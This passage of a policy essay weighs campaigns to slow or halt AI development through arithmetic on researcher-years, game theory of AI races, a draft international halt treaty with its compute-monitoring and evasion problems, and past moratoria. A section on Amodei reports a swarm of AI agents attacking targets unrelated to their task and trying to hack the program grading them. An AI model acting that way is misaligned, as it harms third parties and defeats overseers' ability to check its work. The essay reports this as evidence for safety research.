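The value of the additional 1,200 researcher-years depends on the problem. If making AI safe takes about 4,000 researcher-years, only campaigning and recruiting together provide enough. If it takes 1,000, neither was necessary. Between these cases, returns can diminish steadily. If the value of safety work rises with the logarithm of researcher-years, doubling the time adds the same value whether or not the field has also doubled. Campaigning and recruiting then neither raise nor lower each other's value, though they may still compete for the same money and staff.

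### How much depends on the chosen numbers

If the safety field has 1,200 people, a month's delay is worth 100 researcher-years instead of 50. The figures of 30,000 capabilities researchers and two years are only illustrative. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord said he thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

With ten years left, one person staying out of capabilities research delays AGI by about three hours, while joining safety research adds 10 researcher-years, still 50 times as much as the delay adds. The campaign looks better by comparison, since a month's delay still adds 50 researcher-years but matching it now takes five recruits. People who expect AGI soon therefore have more reason to prefer delay to recruiting, provided they think delay is achievable in the time left.

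The calculation also assumes that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, which is probably wrong because researchers duplicate one another's work. If progress rises only with the square root of their number, one person abstaining from capabilities research delays AI by about 18 minutes, and joining safety research does 100 times as much good. But some people speed up progress far more than the average researcher. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A three-day delay would give a field of 600 safety researchers about 5 more researcher-years. For someone with that much influence, abstaining could do more good than two years as an ordinary safety researcher.

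### If computing power sets the pace

An AI company with more ideas than chips to test them on may hardly slow down when a researcher leaves. Suppose progress is proportional to c^0.2 × K^0.8, where c is the number of capabilities researchers and K is the amount of computing power. One researcher abstaining from capabilities work would then delay dangerous AI by only 7 minutes. Over two years, cutting the number of capabilities researchers by 10% would delay it by about 16 days and give the safety field 26 more researcher-years. Cutting computing power by 10% would delay it by about two months and give the field 106 more researcher-years.

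These exponents are invented, but if chips matter anything like this much, a campaign for delay should concentrate on chips rather than staff. It would also have to make sure that safety researchers keep their chips. If they lost 10% of them too, and their work depended on chips to the same degree, the drop in their output would exactly cancel the extra time.

### If the research has to happen in sequence

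Adding researchers doesn't help much when each step of the work depends on the one before. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined that aligning AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four lines of research that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI were 26 years away, losing two years would leave too little time to finish those four lines, even if the field got all 900 of the other researcher-years in exchange.

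A delay is worth more in this model than the researcher-year sum suggests, because it gives slow research more time. Suppose each extra year is worth w researcher-years to the slow research, on top of the 600 that the field does in that year. Abstaining for two years is then worth (600 + w)/15,000 researcher-years, which equals the value of joining only if w is 29,400, or 49 years of the whole field's work. One commenter on Soares's post similarly guessed, without doing the arithmetic, that Soares would gain much more from someone starting work he valued than from someone stopping capabilities research. A much smaller w makes a difference to the value of a campaign. If w is 600, a month's delay is worth 100 researcher-years instead of 50.

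Slow research is also a reason to start early. If people are working on only three of Soares's four lines of research, someone who starts the fourth with 25 years to go may determine whether the effort succeeds. But if alignment needed 25 years and only two remained, a month's delay would achieve nothing, and even a delay until 2040 would be too short.

It is hard to say how much alignment research must be done in sequence. A commenter noted that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas adding people can speed up engineering a great deal, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment was still far from being a well-specified engineering problem. The agents in Chen's study have since shown that some safety research can proceed in parallel, at least where someone has already built a test. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord compared sequential research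 to a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one storey before starting the next. He was unsure how early such work had to begin, and the business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most.

Capabilities research may also have slow steps that hold up the rest of the work. If so, losing one researcher delays it by less than 35 minutes, unless that person was working on one of those steps.

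### If safety work helps only near the end

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, because people might study the wrong problem or lack tools that would make the work easier. Amodei makes a similar claim about more recent work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls for slower progress so that efforts to prevent the risks can keep up, but he considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) recounts that he compared studying alignment on the models of that time to learning human psychology from bacteria. Amodei ran a company that kept building models after 2023, so he has an interest in believing this. Early work also isn't always wasted. For example, RLHF was used on simulated robots before it was used on language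 models.

Suppose instead that only the last six months of safety work count. A new researcher adds half a researcher-year, and abstaining for the whole two years adds a hundredth of a researcher-year, so joining is still worth 50 times as much. The value of a one-month delay now depends on when it happens.

| When the month's delay happens | Useful researcher-years added | New researchers needed to match it |
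|---|---|---|
| Before the last six months | 0 | 0 |
| Spread evenly over the two years | 12.5 | 25 |
| During the last six months | 50 | 100 |

If AI agents multiplied the safety field's output tenfold by then, the last row would be worth 500 researcher-years. An early delay might still help a little by giving the field time to grow.

Bostrom's 2026 paper models the timing in more detail. He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress before AGI exists and very rapid progress for weeks or months afterwards, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Progress stays fast for about another year and then slows. For many of the settings he tried, the best plan was to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. In some cases it was even worth speeding up progress towards AGI.

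His rates of progress are assumptions, and he counts only the interests of people alive now, which strengthens the case against waiting because many of them would die in the meantime. Someone who also cares about future generations should accept longer delays. On either view, the plan has a practical weakness because it depends on someone recognising the right moment to stop. Campaigners who wait for that moment may not have time to win a pause, while those who succeed early may use up public patience on months that add little to safety.

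## Whether a campaign could halt AI research

Even a short delay would help safety researchers a lot, so the case against campaigning has to be that campaigns fail or backfire. For years, many people who were worried about AI assumed they would. Grace complained in 2022 that these people had dismissed slowing AI without studying it. She wrote that they would spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet call it delusional to try to coordinate a lot of people. She only tentatively favoured trying to slow AI, but she objected to the double standard because nobody had shown that slowing AI was harder than making it safe.

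In 2012, the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed with Goertzel that people were unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. By 2025, four of the institute's researchers had drafted a treaty to halt AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that would last until people can develop superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium through a limit on computing power and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

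### If other countries carry on

The most common objection is that if some companies or countries stop, others will overtake them. Scher and colleagues accept this, and estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

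By the measure used for campaigns above, a six-month delay would still give 600 safety researchers 300 more researcher-years. The objection is about who would be ahead afterwards. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes a camp that thinks superintelligence is inevitable, often because of capitalism or China, and therefore wants its own company or country to build it first.

Grace replied that a race to build something that may kill the winner differs from an ordinary arms race. She compared three simple two-player games. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. In the second and third games, building may also destroy everything, in which case each player loses 10 units. The table shows one player's average result.

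| What happens | Ordinary arms race | Building always destroys everything | Building destroys everything half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You build alone | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

In an ordinary race, each side does best by building, no matter what its rival does. If building always destroys everything, neither side should ever build. In a third case, each side does best by copying its rival, so if both have stopped and trust each other, neither gains by starting again.

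With these payoffs, the ordinary arms race continues until the chance of destruction reaches 45%. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, far below that threshold. But the game's payoffs make extinction no worse than losing the race. If extinction is more than eight times as bad as losing, a 10% risk is enough to make a mutual halt stable.

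Stopping alone is harder to justify. If your rival is going to build anyway, these payoffs favour building until the risk reaches 90%, however bad extinction is, because stopping doesn't remove the danger your rival creates. This assumes that a second builder adds no risk, which is doubtful if racing leaves both sides less time for safety. If extinction is a hundred times as bad as losing and the risk is 10% with one builder, staying out is the better choice even if joining in would raise the risk by only one percentage point.

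Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, an unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with a mediocre future. Your opponent spends nothing on safety, gets half the benefit of your safety research, and would spoil even a safe AGI 5% of the time. You have an even chance of winning if you race too, but are certain to lose if you work only on safety.

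Grace found that you should still work only on safety. By a rough calculation, if you race, the world faces the full 14% risk from an unsafe AGI and half of your opponent's 5%, about 16% in total. If you do safety research instead, the 14% falls to 7% and the full 5% remains, about 12% in total. She thought these models probably weren't very good, but they show that it isn't obvious when a country should race.

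These results depend on what governments believe. A government that thinks the risk is 1% will treat AI as an ordinary arms race. A campaign that convinces several governments of the danger therefore changes their incentives to race, but one that only wins a law in one country leaves its rivals as keen as before. Grace was fairly optimistic about persuasion. She pointed out that the whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty, because almost everyone can see that it is a bad idea. She also noted that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

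The researcher Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic. He argues that governments have repeatedly tried and failed to get rid of tax havens because any country that stays out of an agreement attracts other countries' capital. Advanced AI might make a country that held out far richer than low taxes could. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a country that builds an uncontrollable AI endangers itself, while a tax haven's low rates don't put it in danger. Building frontier AI also takes a great many chips, which other countries can try to stop a country from getting, whereas becoming a tax haven takes little more than a change in the law.

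### What a halt would have to monitor

Scher and colleagues propose banning any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to bring every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows why the size of a hidden group of chips matters.

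| Number of H100s | Time to reach the banned level | How hard they are to find | Planned deadline for registering them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Becoming difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

The largest data centres take up a lot of land and give off a lot of heat. Ten thousand H100s draw about seven megawatts, excluding cooling, so inspectors could look for unusual electricity use. They might also have to visit aluminium smelters to check that nobody had secretly converted them into data centres. Governments could track new chips from the factory, since one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

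Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would fill a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000 chips, each able to train a banned model in under two weeks. But a model needing a hundred times as much computation would take one of these clusters more than three years, so a secret project could break the rules long before it could compete with today's largest legal data centres.

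The timetable for finding small clusters also looks too optimistic. The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster of more than 16 H100s, while the plan in its appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters.

People could go on using existing AI models, so inspectors would have to tell whether chips were running an old model or training a new one. In 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a model did, so slow cables could make training impractical while leaving chatbots available. Inspectors could also use tamper-proof cameras, or repeat some of a data centre's declared work and compare the results. Secure devices for checking chips remotely might take another two to five years to develop, so at first inspectors would need continuous access to data centres.

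Algorithms are much easier to hide than data centres. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in about a week. One estimate credits a single idea, the transformer design behind today's language models, with cutting the computing power needed by a factor of seven, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

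For this reason the treaty would also ban some research, including better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model on scattered chips, and more efficient AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Only about 5,000 technical staff work at the leading AI companies, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, though about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. A large secret project would probably leak, but a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

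Governments have tried to control research like this before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it. In the 1990s an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would be less likely to sell their knowledge. But inspectors can look for the uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon also needs, while a better algorithm may need nothing they could find.

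Someone would also have to decide which research to ban. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, argued that the distinction between capabilities and alignment is useful to a person choosing a project but too blurry to organise a society around. People disagree about where the line falls, and many researchers work on both sides of it. The draft leaves the decision to a new international body. In 2017 such a body would have had to decide whether RLHF was a safety technique or a step towards better commercial chatbots, and people still disagree about that.

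The plan has also become harder to carry out since Scher and colleagues published it. They focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by running. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about 26% of the company's research and development. People could now do banned research by running an existing model on chips they are allowed to use. Besides checking whether anyone is training a new model, inspectors would have to check what existing models are doing, which Scher and colleagues already thought would be much harder. Nobody can recall models whose weights are already public.

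The treaty also has political weaknesses. A country that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection within 24 hours, but the treaty's executive council would have to approve it unanimously. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection on its own soil. Both could still use their intelligence agencies to look for cheating, and a veto would itself look suspicious. A country could also withdraw with a year's notice. It would have to give up its large chip clusters first, but this might be hard to enforce. North Korea kept its nuclear programme after leaving the non-proliferation treaty, despite sanctions.

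Barnett doubts that anyone could maintain a ban for more than a few decades without a global police state. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, progress in hardware could cancel the increase within about a decade. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues aims to prevent this by restricting research on chips as well as algorithms. A halt of a few years looks technically possible if the United States and China both want it, but one lasting decades would depend on these research restrictions, which are the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

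### Whether the most careful developers stop first

Voluntary restraint appeals most to people who already worry about safety. Grace reports the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that criticising AI companies will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones, leaving the reckless ones to develop advanced AI first.

Suppose two companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one does it and 20% if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 15%. If only the careful company stops for good, the risk rises to 20%. The halt then does harm unless safety researchers use the extra time to cut the careless company's risk by at least a quarter, which requires the company to use what they find.

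The effect of the careful company's departure depends on how much safer it is than the other company. If its risk were 19% instead of 10%, its departure would raise the overall risk by only half a percentage point. Grace suspects that people exaggerate such differences. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the good intentions of whoever switches it on won't help much.

The objection that a pause would let careless companies take the lead is strongest against campaigns that ask companies to stop one by one. A law or treaty would bind the careless companies too, though they would be the most likely to hide chips or move abroad. A leading company can also pause briefly without losing its lead, for example for two months if it is three months ahead. Asking a company to promise to stop only if its rivals do avoids the problem almost completely, but the promise has no effect until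 someone persuades the rivals to stop.

### Whether a campaign makes enemies of AI researchers

In the 2010 discussion of Goertzel's post, one commenter warned that trying to ban AI research would make bitter enemies of academics and companies, the people with the most power to reduce the risk. Others have repeated the warning since. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who thought regulation to slow AGI research would fail and would lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". A commenter on another forum argued that it was unwise to turn AI researchers' mild indifference into opposition, because they had far more power than the people worried about them.

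A campaign could set back safety research substantially. If it annoyed AI companies so much that a tenth of 600 safety researchers lost their jobs or their access to models, the field would lose 120 researcher-years over two years. To make up for that, the campaign would have to delay dangerous AI by nearly three months.

Grace had two main replies. The first was that many AI researchers think their own field is dangerous, so a campaign for caution is on their side. In surveys, the median researcher gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of causing human extinction. The second was that people outside the safety community can campaign too, such as trade unionists or retired politicians, who may not need to stay on good terms with AI companies as a safety researcher might.

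Her first reply has become more convincing now that more than a thousand AI employees, as well as Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, have spoken in favor of slower progress. Campaigners who ask for slower progress now have allies inside the companies that the 2010 commenter expected to become enemies.

But these people have mostly asked for pacing, and a halt would put many of their colleagues out of work. Chief executives of leading companies may also much prefer a slowdown that preserves their lead to a ban that ends it. So the old warning is a weak objection to campaigns for slower progress, but it could still hold for a campaign to stop AI research altogether, especially one that treats researchers as villains.

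The commenter in 2010 also failed to foresee that a campaign might offend potential allies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI companies to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. Its letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), it also drew heartfelt criticism from many people working on AI policy and governance, and revealed a growing conflict between those most worried about AI's present effects and those most worried about its future. Some critics thought the letter distracted from harm AI companies were already doing. These critics would have been useful allies, since they and the letter's supporters both want more oversight of AI companies.

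Ngo worried about what campaigning would do to the safety community. He contrasted two futures, and admitted to exaggerating both. In one, AI safety attracts the best young researchers because its members know the most about AI models. When the public demands regulation, many competent people are ready to help write it. In the other, AI safety becomes like the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away many of the most able researchers, and its members oppose useful safety research much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. The regulations it wins have many gaps because the movement puts making a statement first. He said that people in safety circles had called a friend of his, a machine learning researcher, "worse than Hitler".

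One reader replied that the opposite story was just as easy to tell. The researchers might make slow progress and fail, while the movement built a broad coalition and won national laws and international cooperation, much as environmentalists had helped bring enormous sums into clean energy. Ngo agreed that climate activists had done well at attracting money, but he thought it would speed up alignment less than it had renewable energy, because progress in alignment is harder to measure and the target moves faster.

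Others questioned Ngo's examples. He had mentioned people who hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because they felt it contributed to the problem, and some readers thought that was a reasonable way to treat a company they considered dangerous. Ngo had disclosed that he worked at OpenAI, which gave him an interest in the matter. He asked people to think about how campaigning for a pause would affect the field's culture, not to stop campaigning. That is sensible advice, but the two futures he described don't show that campaigning leads to the second. Safety researchers and campaigners can work in separate organisations, which should make it easier for the researchers to keep the curiosity he wanted to protect.

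### Whether a moratorium spoils better policy

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. A week later Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose it. He thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected, because several private companies lead it, democracies control most of the supply chain, and the need for huge data centres keeps it visible. He argues that a moratorium could undo these advantages.

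He expects the bill to fail because its support comes from the populist left and right. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and moderates tend to distrust an idea that appeals to both extremes. The Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the bill's aims, but earlier ideas that Sanders and Hawley shared, such as a cap on credit card interest, made no progress.

Leicht is even more worried about what happens if the campaign succeeds. People who fear for their jobs or dislike big technology companies have more influence than people who fear extinction, so they would decide the details of a pause. Politicians would want a victory before the next presidential primaries, so they would pass a moratorium at home and leave the treaty for later, although a pause needs the treaty to work. Companies, chips and researchers would then move abroad. The Sanders bill would restrict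 chip exports to prevent this, but Leicht thinks supply chains would shift over time. A single country that refused to join a treaty could become a haven for AI development.

A later reviewer of Grace's essay thought most of her arguments were good, but had a related worry about allies. The reviewer noticed that the arguments winning support for slowing AI were often about jobs, copyright or disinformation, and that anyone convinced by those arguments would have to oppose a great deal of other technology too. The reviewer thought alliances with such people were probably worthwhile, but found it hard to ally with people without coming to share their beliefs.

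Campaigners often answer that an extreme demand makes moderate ones look reasonable, which political scientists call the radical flank effect. One of Ngo's readers said that research on climate and animal activism mostly supports this. Leicht replies that the effect requires moderates who share the radicals' goals, and that the moratorium has no such moderates. Within hours of the bill's introduction, moderate Democrats were calling it "idiocy" and "China First". He also thinks moderates who borrow from the campaign will adopt its fear of unemployment but not its fear of extinction.

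His two main predictions are that a moratorium will fail and that the version most likely to pass would be a bad one. The more certain the first is, the less the second matters. If a moratorium does fail, his case depends on the claim that the attempt damages other AI policy, and he has little evidence for this. The senators who attacked the bill might have opposed a milder one as well. Later in 2026, senators from both parties negotiated over an AI safety bill, so the moratorium bill hadn't stopped them from working on the subject, though those talks stalled.

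Leicht also predicts that moderates will condemn the moratorium to show that their own proposals aren't hostile to technology. He counts this as a failure for the campaigners, but it could help his plan. The plan begins with rules on transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, followed by independent audits and then narrow laws to fix any problems the auditors find. The campaign will have helped if attacking the moratorium lets senators vote for those first rules without seeming to oppose progress.

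His best point is that an American moratorium could come years before a treaty, or without one. Campaigners can reduce this danger by choosing what to ask for first. Scher and colleagues describe a sequence in which the United States and China first share information, then warn each other of large training runs, then test ways of checking how chips are used, and only then agree to limits. The early steps would not require either country to fall behind. Campaigners could also ask for a moratorium that takes effect only when other countries accept the same limits.

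### Earlier moratoria

Barnett divides past moratoria into those that people soon lifted and those that became permanent. He counts the 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering and the 2014 American pause on risky virus research as short-lived. He counts the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit as permanent, along with the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which led to a treaty in 1963.

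The groups aren't quite that separate. The nuclear test moratorium ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the treaty later restored part of it. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, another of Barnett's examples, was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out.

Scientists themselves began the 1974 moratorium on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. That July, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments. Researchers complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety guidelines. The guidelines still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

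In 1974, few laboratories could do recombinant DNA research, most of them depended on public money, and no industry had products to sell. The pause also lasted only about seven months. AI employees who call for slower development resemble Paul Berg's group in asking for limits on their own work, but they work for competing companies, and their managers can overrule them.

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious, and asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The pause lasted a little over three years, until officials had set up a way to review such experiments. The pause worked because the government controlled the money, but it didn't bind privately funded laboratories or other countries. In 2025 the government again suspended funding for dangerous research of this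 kind.

No single funder could halt frontier AI research, which runs mainly on private money. Control of the chips would come closest to that power. The 2014 pause ended once officials had a review process, a condition people know how to meet. Barnett expects an AI pause to be harder to end, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI isn't hiding its intentions. He put the chance of open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10% to 50%. He thought such restrictions would probably do more harm than good, but his estimate implies that a halt is more plausible than Leicht supposes.

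Human cloning and inherited gene editing are better evidence that restraint can last. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning since scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued such techniques, despite the possible competitive advantage, and have held back without an explicit agreement.

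Several things have helped these bans hold. Most people find the idea of cloning a child repugnant, doctors who broke the rules would risk their careers, and a country that wanted cleverer citizens would have to wait about twenty years for them to grow up. AI companies, by contrast, can sell a better model within months. He Jiankui's experiment also directly affected only a few children, so the ban held even though he broke it. If one forbidden AI could threaten everyone, a halt would need far better compliance than any of these bans has had.

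Grace gives other examples in which people gave up large benefits by holding back a technology. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year worldwide. This shows that people don't always develop a valuable technology as soon as they can, but in this case no country was afraid that a rival would get the vaccine first.

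The nuclear test treaty is a closer parallel to AI, because the countries that signed it were rivals in an arms race. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where they were difficult to detect, and both sides kept testing there for decades. An AI treaty that covered only what inspectors can easily detect would stop the largest training runs but leave people free to improve algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for frontier training grows four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms contribute a further factor of three. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress on a logarithmic scale would slow to a little over 40% of its present rate, but it would not halt.

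## Whether a halt would make AI safer

Even a halt that governments could enforce might not make AI safer. Measuring its benefit in researcher-years assumes that safety researchers can use the extra time well, that AI development later resumes where it stopped, and that the halt itself does no harm. Critics of a pause have challenged all three assumptions.

### The jump when a pause ends

An overhang is a stock of unused chips or ideas that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Suppose the computing power used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, close to the recent rate, and governments ban runs larger than today's for two years. The table sets the computing power of today's largest run at 1.

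| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Two-year pause, companies keep adding chips | 1 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Two-year pause on training and on adding chips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Two-year pause, then a limit that rises fourfold a year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

In the second row, the largest run grows by a factor of 16 on the day the pause ends, and from then on AI is where it would have been without the pause. The pause doesn't delay dangerous AI at all if it needs a run of size 64, and delays it by about four months if it needs a run of size 10.

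The jump itself could also be dangerous. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps. When each model is only modestly more capable than the last, people can use well-tested older models to help align the new one and have time to correct mistakes. If a fourfold step carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and a sixteenfold jump carries 6%, two fourfold steps carry about 4%. A pause that replaces those two steps with one jump therefore raises the risk unless safety researchers use it to cut the risk of the jump by at least a third.

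The last two rows of the table show how to avoid the jump. If nobody adds chips during the pause, there is no stockpile. But Belrose expected real pauses to let chip development continue, because graphics chips have many other uses. The performance of graphics chips for a given price doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much performance after a ten-year pause.

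If governments raise the limit gradually, companies can't use their whole stockpile of chips at once, but governments would have to enforce the limit long after the pause was officially over. In year 4 of the example, companies own enough chips for a run 16 times as large as the law allows. Algorithmic progress can also accumulate during a pause. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing power a model needs by two-thirds each year, two years of progress would have the same effect as a ninefold increase in chips, so a freeze on chips alone isn't enough.

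The second row assumes that companies would go on buying chips at the old rate while the law stopped them from training larger models. They would have some reason to, because they could still sell access to existing models, but investors might lose interest. If spending on chips then stayed flat and only the price of computing power fell, companies could buy 1.7 times as much computing power after two years instead of 16 times as much, so the overhang would be much smaller.

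Belrose also assumed that progress would be gradual without a pause, an assumption that looks weaker now. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a graph from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows a similar acceleration over the past year in how well models predict text during pretraining. If a jump is coming even without a pause, the overhang argument is much weaker, because a pause might only replace an early jump with a later one.

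### What researchers would study

Belrose's other main argument was that a pause would stall alignment research. Researchers test an idea on a model, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned than it was. Belrose thought jailbreaks showed only that people could trick it, as they can trick well-meaning humans.

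As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 was released in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Belrose thought some of this work may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas about how AI would behave, and expected a pause to bring another such "winter".

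But a pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, whereas before 2020 they had no capable language models. Another part of Belrose's essay counts against the prediction. Belrose calls neural networks "white boxes" because anyone with access can read and change every number inside them, which nobody can do with a brain. In 2023 researchers could explain very little of what those numbers did, so they would have had plenty to investigate during a pause. Several commenters on the essay doubted that alignment research needed larger models.

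Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023 but thinks the situation has changed. He wrote in September 2026 that anyone proposing a pause always had to answer what they would do with the extra time. Models in 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so there was little of that behaviour to study. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

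Amodei's main example is the attack on Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Researchers can now try to find out what in the agents' training led to this behavior and whether different training prevents it.

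Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment. He opposes a halt, which he has called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build AI first. But his argument about evidence supports a halt as well as slower progress, since researchers could still study today's models.

Amodei had an interest in the timing of his call for slower AI progress. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was then winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company gains more from a slowdown when it is ahead than when it is catching up. But outsiders don't have to rely on Amodei's account of what AI agents now do, because OpenAI's agents did the same to another company.

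Safety researchers could also do a lot with the AI agents they already have, as the experiment by Chen and colleagues showed. They could continue this kind of work under a halt that let people keep using existing models, as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would.

Researchers would probably learn less each year, though. Suppose that learning everything they could from today's models would cut the risk by 60%, and that they learn half of what remains each year. They would cut the risk by 30% after one year, 45% after two and 56% after four. A two-year halt would provide three-quarters of the possible benefit, and a ten-year halt not much more than a four-year one. To cut the risk by more than 60%, they would need a more capable model.

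This favours several short stops over a single long one. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that people need enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure the next stage's models won't destroy humanity. With several stops, researchers could check at each stage whether methods that worked on the old models still work on the new ones.

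Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, because he doesn't think people are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how fast extra time lowers the risk, and neither has measured it.

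Existing proposals may not even provide Amodei's year or two. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled a rule requiring companies to wait 60 days before using a new model in their own research. They found it would delay superintelligence by about four months, because the companies would continue their research with a model that was only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would gain about a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover.

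### A pause that never ends

Barnett worries that a pause might never end. He is unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, but expects each added year to bring less benefit while the drawbacks may grow. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, keep extending a temporary ban, or set safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them. He compares the last case with nuclear power in the United States, which is legal but has barely grown since 1990. An overhang makes a ban harder to end, because officials who expect a dangerous jump in AI capabilities when they lift it have a good reason to keep it.

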